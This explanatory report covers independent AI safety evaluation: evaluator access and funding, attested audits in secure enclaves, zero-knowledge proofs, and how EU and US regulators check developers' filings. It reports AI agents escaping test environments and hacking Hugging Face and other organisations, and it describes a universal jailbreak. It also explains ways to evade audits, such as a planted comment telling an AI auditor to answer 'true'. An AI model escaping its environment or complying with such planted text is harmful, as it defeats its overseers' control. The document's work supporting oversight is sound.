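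Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Such a response might be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

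In the 86 per cent figure, a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. This is itself a problem, because a customer deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether its flaws have been fixed.

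A developer's documented response to a problem doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. In April 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that they now worked.

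The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, medicines, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix could make companies' responses more consistent. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports follow an informal version of this procedure, in which METR raises an issue, Anthropic revises the text, and METR reviews it again. This works well for errors in a document, but correcting a report doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

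On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the document, which President Trump presented at the White House, they also pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions.

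The pledge is voluntary, and РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that it contains no clear instructions for conducting the reviews. A company could probably hire an evaluator for a few days, reserve the right to approve the report, and still keep the pledge. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

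### Access as a favour

When outside evaluations are voluntary, a company can choose an evaluator it likes and set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator in this position can report the short deadline, as SecureBio did, but can't refuse it without giving up the work.

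Most of METR's published evaluations have also depended on developers' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without any company's involvement. METR can test any public model this way, but it can't test unreleased models, and testing a public model doesn't show how the developer trained it.

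In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced the decision to offer a silent exit, and that it had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions and describes the exercise as a pilot that was never meant to provide robust accountability. It argues that evaluators and companies can work out the mechanics faster outside a formal oversight relationship. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it weakens each time regulators or customers treat the results as if they came from formal oversight. In October 2026, METR proposed stricter terms for future work, including private interviews with staff, timely publication,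 and openness about redactions and limits on access.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish in some negotiations, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

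Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text. But according to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report it helped prepare on its agents' disruption of the AI platform Hugging Face. The researchers said the main conclusions had stayed the same.

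### Payment and other ties

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded mostly by donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't seem short of money, since its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026.

METR refuses fees from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It has disclosed that this access, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing access.

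Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our norms* that evaluators should receive fair pay, and it generally asks the parties it works for to pay market rates. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company. These rules address the crudest conflicts of interest, but evaluators still have an incentive to please a client who might commission the next evaluation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

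An evaluator may also have business ties to a developer that are unrelated to the evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership under which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring disclosure of such relationships and a waiting period before people can move between AI companies and auditors.

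### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices will carry trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers who sat in on interviews could discourage employees from speaking openly and would make it hard to satisfy METR's request for private interviews. The second measure could make it harder for one team to study several companies, as METR did in the spring.

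METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality meant to prevent leaks. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by code name. Leaks remain a risk. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

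Anthropic defended the redactions to the August to October study partly on safety grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that describing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could show other companies how to go faster, and so increase the risks that METR was studying.

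The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the redacted material. It is a reason to limit who reads the evidence, but it doesn't justify restricting access to METR and Anthropic alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The blogger thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

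## Running safety evaluations inside attested hardware

METR's staff rely on Anthropic for what they see, even with desks and computers at the company, and Anthropic has to trust them to keep its secrets. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 design from the University of Cambridge, would reduce how much each side has to trust the other. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor, which releases only a score and a signed record. Customers could later use the record to check that an answer came from the model that got the score.

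### How an attested audit works

The design has three stages, each in a fresh TEE. The developer can first compress the model, the auditor then tests it, and finally customers use it. The test goes like this:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image and generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
2. The chip signs a report containing a hash of the software and the public key.
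3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them, and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
5. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the software that does the measuring and signing.
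6. The test code produces a single overall score.
7. The chip signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The TEE publishes the record in a public log and shuts down.

The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise the machine's owner could show the developer a genuine report with the owner's own key, then decrypt the weights when they arrived. Limiting the output to one score also protects both sides, because an auditor who could output anything might write test code that prints the weights.

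The paper is inconsistent about the last step. In the text, the signature covers the score, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone building the system should follow the text, because the pseudocode would let a developer put a different score next to a valid signature.

When a customer uses the model, a new TEE downloads the test record and includes it in a signed report. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the record. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt and gets a reply with a signature linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. If the reply is dangerous, the customer can take it to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something, and the developer can't easily claim that it came from another model. The signature covers a hidden system prompt or a filter only if the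 developer includes it in the measured software.

### What the prototype cost

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE (also called an enclave). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight because the enclave had little memory. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

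| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor, which costs $2.61.

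Most of the cost difference comes from not using a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only a tenth, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much because some cores had to stay outside the enclave to run the host system. Together, the slowdown and the more expensive machine make the enclave 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor.

A test that generates a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU, which is affordable either way. Time is a bigger problem, because the test would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with 83 minutes on the GPU. AISI has given models up to 100 million tokens for a hacking test. Generating that many at the prototype's speed would take 1.7 years.

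### A score for one model, attached to another

The optional first stage exists because a large model may not fit in the enclave. The TEE takes in the full model, compresses it and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions. The auditor can then test the compressed version while the developer serves the full one. Customers receive a signature that links the full model to the compressed model's score.

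This is the weakest part of the design. The record proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the full model answered 58.9 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly and the compressed one 51.4 per cent. Part of the gap may come from a difference in how much text each could take in. If the questions had been about weapons, the test would have understated what the customers' model could do.

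The researchers also compared toxicity at three levels of compression and found rates of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 per cent. They suggest that even heavy compression might have little effect on toxicity. But these rates represent 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, far too few to detect anything except a large change. Kadadekar tested other small models and found that some compressed versions refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals. A regulator could probably tolerate an error in that direction, which would make the full model look less safe than it is, but a test that understates a dangerous ability is worse.

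The paper suggests that the same stage could cover fine-tuning. That would make the link between the tested version and the one customers get much weaker, because developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. A developer could truthfully prove that a model that refuses harmful requests came from one that doesn't. The simplest remedy is to test the version that customers will get. If that version doesn't fit in the enclave, the auditor could run a smaller set of questions on both versions outside the enclave and publish the difference, but this would expose those questions.

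### Enclaves on graphics chips

In 2025, the Cambridge researchers expected an overhead of about five times even for an enclave using a GPU, but later measurements are much lower.

NVIDIA's recent AI chips have a confidential mode, in which the GPU encrypts its traffic to and from the main processor and signs a report about its state. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of this mode with Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 chip. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the results on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the confidential computing service.

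| Test | Model | Extra time in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues, one request at a time | Llama-3.1-8B | 74% longer between tokens |
| Schambach and colleagues, 64 requests at a time | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% longer between tokens |
| Pour Demain, normal use | GLM-5.1 | 6.7% |
| Pour Demain, recording the model's internal activity | GLM-5.1 | 33.4% |

The calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between the GPU and the main processor, so it slows jobs with many short exchanges the most. This probably explains why the small model slowed down more, since it spends less time calculating each token. If the hourly price stayed the same, an overhead between 6.7 and 74 per cent would raise the GPU's cost per 100,000 tokens from $0.12 to between $0.13 and $0.21.

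Recording the model's internal activity adds more time because the GPU can't replay a stored sequence of instructions for each token, as it normally does. Instead, the main processor has to issue the instructions one at a time. The percentages don't include the slowdown from losing this replay. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings of another model, a job took 0.445 seconds in normal use outside confidential mode and 2.168 seconds with the recording tool in confidential mode, almost five times as long.

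An evaluator might accept that delay because this kind of access could provide the evidence from inside a model that Seth and Sankarapu want. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators signals from a model's internals but not its weights. Controls on outgoing data would limit how much evaluators could take away, since enough internal data might let someone reconstruct part of the model.

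Model size is still a limit. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a May 2026 report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes confidential computing as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such a model would need several machines with encrypted connections between them.

The verification tools are also immature. In speed tests by Schambach and colleagues, the software didn't recognise some of the H200's measurements, so the researchers skipped those. They also warn that in a common cloud set-up, the host's administrators can open a command line inside the protected machine. Their solution is to release the decryption keys only to the approved program, after checking it separately, and to stop anyone from copying the machine's memory.

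### The first test of a secret model

In August 2026, Google announced that outsiders had tested one of its smaller proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave, with each side's material hidden from the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares exposing the test material to letting a student see the exam questions in advance.

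The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

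In an earlier trial in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and AISI to run GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial gave useful feedback but missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect assets they wanted to keep confidential.

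*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical details of the 2026 pilot. Each side normally has to approve all the code in the enclave, because a hidden program could copy the other side's data and send it out. But both the code that runs a model and the evaluator's test code can contain trade secrets. The paper's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

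In the pilot, Google's code used proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the base software from its source code to confirm that it produced the expected hash, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

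These gaps matter because AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google. The enclave made it harder for Google's staff to see them, even by accident, which is an improvement on sending them through an API. But AVERI still had to trust Google in several places where the full design would have let it check for itself.

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's replies, so readers would have to trust AVERI's grades even if the enclave worked perfectly. Trask and colleagues report no scores. They also describe no way for customers to confirm that Google's public service runs the same weights, which the last stage of the Cambridge design is meant to provide.

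### More parties and an auditor in a box

An audit can involve more than two parties with secrets. One organisation might own the questions, another the grading software and a third the model, while a regulator wants proof that all three took part. Researchers have usually designed a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, another ICML 2026 paper, breaks audits into reusable steps instead. Each step runs in a TEE and produces a signed result that a later step can check before using it.

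The Cambridge design links these building blocks into a chain of compression, testing and use. A regulator could add a separate grading step without redesigning the rest. The researchers also show how two parties could verify each other's models. Their public code runs on Intel's TEE, but the only application they have demonstrated from start to finish so far is a confidential benchmark.

Some audit questions are hard to turn into a benchmark. METR, for example, wanted to know whether Anthropic had penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and had to rely on the company's answer. In 2026, researchers built prototypes of an "auditor in a box" for such questions. An openly available language model runs inside a TEE, reads the developer's private records and answers questions that the developer and auditor have agreed on. The two parties first sign a plan that fixes the model, its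 instructions and the form of the output, which might be a single yes-or-no answer each week.

The language model can be wrong. If it flags something innocent, the developer could answer with further evidence or propose a second question for the model to answer inside the box. Deliberate deception is harder to handle, because the developer can download the same model and practise until it finds wording that fools the model. Choosing at random between several models would make this tactic less reliable. The box also can't detect records that the developer never put in, so a human auditor with inside access would still have to locate the relevant records and return regularly to check that they reach the box.

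*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) runs an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) to answer yes-or-no questions about private software. The auditor produces a signed transcript that starts from a hash of all the files. A company could hide a comment in the code telling the auditor to answer "true", but it would have to add the comment before the audit began, and the comment would stay in the transcript as evidence. The auditor calls language models outside the TEE, so the company also has to trust whoever runs those models.

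A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. An auditor who could keep asking whether training compute was above or below a given figure would soon know the amount almost exactly, so the developer has to approve the questions as well as the form of the answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without a TEE, that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model on a question and constructs a proof that the committed weights produce the resulting answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without seeing the weights.

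Constructing the proof takes far longer than running the model. In the earlier example, one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds to prove. The pass itself needs about 5.3 × 10^13 operations (two per parameter per token), which would take 0.13 seconds on a chip averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the proof takes about 6,000 times as long. A multiple-choice question needs only one pass, so proving the answers to 500 of them would keep one chip busy for more than four and a half days.

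*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have been closing this gap for two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes them as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

| | Enclave on a GPU | Zero-knowledge proof |
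|---|---|---|
| Extra time | About 7–74% in the tests above | Thousands of times the original computation |
| Can the auditor see the weights? | No | No |
| Can the developer see the questions? | No | Yes, if it runs the model |
| What a reader must trust | The chip makers, the measured software, and whoever controls the machine | The mathematics and the proof software |

The developer has to run the model to construct a zero-knowledge proof, so it needs the auditor's questions. The proof therefore protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's, unless the two sides combine it with other cryptography that is also computationally intensive.

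*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties trust only cryptography, and trusted execution environments (TEEs) when they are willing to trust hardware. Only TEEs are practical today for a safety test with secret questions and a large model. A zero-knowledge proof would suit a public test of a small model, or a few disputed answers that a court wanted to examine.

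### Trusting the chip makers

A TEE's report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA put secret keys, or secrets from which the chips derive them, into their chips and issue certificates showing that the keys are genuine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who could issue such a certificate could sign a report for any software without having the chip. A dishonest chip maker could therefore, in principle, certify a safety test that never took place. The essay calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept.

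Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud host and the chip maker to work together. That is reassuring if they are separate companies with different interests, but in the Cambridge prototype Amazon was both. If Anthropic ran an audit on the same system, Amazon would be vouching for the result while holding a financial stake in Anthropic.

The Cambridge researchers suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false score harder to produce but puts the model's weights and the audit questions at greater risk. Suppose TEEs from three makers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being insecure. The chance that all three are insecure, so that someone could forge all three records, is about 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one could leak the weights or the questions is 14 per cent.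 A developer with valuable weights will probably prefer one maker, while a sceptical regulator will want several.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem overall is that hardware is hard to inspect. Buyers can't see how a company designed a chip or what happened in the factory, and if an auditor were given access to the factory, buyers would have to trust the auditor instead. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have made some progress on open designs, and some commercial products already contain them. But an open design doesn't prove that a factory followed it.

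Errors in what the chip measures may be a more common problem than dishonest chip makers. If a setting that turns off a safety filter isn't part of the measured software, an operator can change it without changing the hash. Gloria Z notes that a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI system heavily emphasized such gaps. Hashing the weights at the wrong moment can cause a similar problem, for instance if the software changes their format after the chip has measured them. Even when every signature is valid, an auditor therefore needs expertise to work out exactly what each hash covers.

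People with physical access to a machine may also be able to defeat a TEE's protections, so it matters who controls the building. Gloria Z concludes that current TEEs aren't secure enough for a treaty between hostile states, but that most of their flaws are fixable.

A national regulator checking a company has less to fear. Intel or NVIDIA would risk a large business by faking one developer's test score, and the regulator could investigate them. The regulator could reasonably accept a TEE's record as good evidence that a test ran as described, as long as it kept a list of chip and software versions with known flaws. A flaw made public later would also cast doubt on older records, since someone may have known about it earlier.

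### What a perfect record leaves open

Even if the chip is secure, the measurements are complete and the auditor tested the model that customers use, the record shows only that this model got this score on these questions. In the prototype's toxicity test, for example, only 1.78 per cent of the prompts, or about 9 out of 500, were attempts to get around the model's safeguards. An attested toxicity rate of 2.4 per cent would therefore be almost no evidence of how the model responds to a determined attacker. A small AI classifier labelled the toxic replies, and the signature would be just as valid if the classifier had made mistakes.

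Secrecy makes this harder to judge, because the public can't read the questions. The hash helps a little, because when the auditor retires the questions, it can publish them with the code, and anyone can check that they match the old record. Until then, readers have to rely on the auditor's reputation or on another expert who has seen the test.

The design also suits benchmarks much better than open-ended testing by experts, because it runs fixed code and releases one number. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and presumably changed their approach as they learned what worked. An enclave could log and sign such a session, but the result would depend on the experts' skill, which a hash cannot measure. An enclave also cannot stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

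A developer could also run many audits and advertise only the best. In the prototype, the same compressed model produced toxic replies at rates of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent on three different machines, which the researchers attributed to randomness in its answers. A public log of every attempt would expose selective reporting. But the design doesn't guard against someone cutting off the machine, so an operator who could guess that a test was going badly could stop it before the TEE published anything. Hiding the questions and replies from the operator makes it much harder to guess how the test is going.

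No developer is publicly known to run its regular safety evaluations this way, and no regulator is publicly known to require or check attested records. Google's pilot is the closest case, and one of its two evaluators was a government institute. Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review had replaced hardware speed as the main obstacle. Companies already use TEEs in commercial AI products to keep users' conversations private, so much of the necessary technology is already in use. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights. In the US, NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

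## What regulators receive and how far they check it

Regulators mostly work from ordinary documents that developers write, not from records signed by a chip. Most of the relevant laws let regulators check these documents but don't require anyone to. The table compares five regimes that are in force or will be by January 2027.

| Regime | What the developer provides, to whom and when | Must anyone verify it? | Penalty for a false statement |
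|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the AI Office: a compute notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold, reports of serious incidents and, from signatories of the Code of Practice, a safety framework and a Model Report by the time of release | No, but the Commission may | For a misleading answer to a formal request, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | To the public: a safety framework, and a report on each new model before release. To the Office of Emergency Services: a summary of risks from internal use every three months, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
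| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: incident reports within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Documents similar to California's | Yes, an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Not confirmed |
| US voluntary framework, from June 2026 | To the federal government: access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release | No published rule requires it | None announced, though knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime under general law |

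California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York uses the same cut-off, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

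A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million for a misleading answer. In California, a single false statement would cost it at most $1 million, about half an hour's revenue. California's law also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company of that size would probably fear the publicity of a court case more than the fine.

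### The EU's procedure on paper

Developers send documents to the European Commission through its secure platform, EU SEND. These include notifications, incident reports, the documents that the Code of Practice calls for, and requests to reassess whether a model still poses systemic risk. Developers that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, must instead explain how they will comply with the AI Act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

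To go beyond what a developer has filed, the Commission can use three articles of the AI Act, all enforceable since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a compute declaration, that could include the logs and invoices that a notification leaves out. The request must give a purpose and a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. A developer remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers write it. The article covers the model's developer but not its cloud host, so the Commission would probably get the host's invoices from the developer, whose figures it wanted to check.

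If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can ask for access to everything the developer's own staff can see, and more. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access it can order, including an API, the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs.

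The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that their test questions stay secret. If the tests run on the developer's machines, though, the Commission would have to trust that the logging was off. Taking a copy of the weights would remove that doubt, but the Commission would then need enough computing power to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft.

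The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, staff or resources, and any contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons.

Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, based on evidence that only suggests a breach. Before fining a developer, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

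In September 2026, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls in connection with OpenAI's runaway agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first such mention. The spokesman also said that the Act was "fully enforced". That is true in the sense that the Commission's three legal powers were in force, but it had used only the first of them.

### What the Commission has asked so far

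The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

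More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright and training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges developers to answer. Developers of the most advanced models got additional questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says these covered protection against theft by people or by other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what developers do about evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

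The Belfer Center's study could count only companies' public responses to recommendations. The Commission can also ask whether a company fixed a flaw without announcing it, and can fine the company for a misleading answer. There is no public sign that the Commission asked for compute logs or raw test results.

Two incidents from July then took up much of the AI Office's attention. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

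On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission asked because it still lacked an overall picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

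The last point is a problem for any system that relies on reports. A fine can discourage a company from lying or staying silent, but even an honest company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

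These proceedings may have to settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but might struggle to inspect the test environment beforehand, when an inspection would be most useful. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

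No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand it. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had obtained access to the model after a three-month delay. Voluntary access is useful, but it lets the company choose the model, the time and the terms.

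### The people who would do the checking

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Press counts of the unit were slightly lower, at 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico.

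The unit had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct experience in AI safety. A researcher cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that the work will probably take more than 150 people. The article attributes the slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with AI companies' salaries.

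AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people. If all of them joined the safety unit, its staff would roughly double. But 38 is so close to the counts of the unit's existing staff that the report may be describing people who already work there.

If a thorough check of one model takes five people three months, a unit of 36 people that did nothing else could complete about 28 a year. That might cover the major releases from the leading developers, but the same people also have to read incident reports, write requests and prepare legal cases.

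The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of independent experts, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance with safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. The Commission has also hired outside researchers, some of them from METR, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Politico. The same article says that OpenAI's researchers brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Such overlap shows that the independence rule will be hard to apply, because the most experienced evaluators have often already worked with developers. The rule requires the Commission to consider these ties but doesn't require it to exclude everyone who has them.

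The AI Office can rely partly on others to find problems. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about the model's developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These companies may be the first to notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation.

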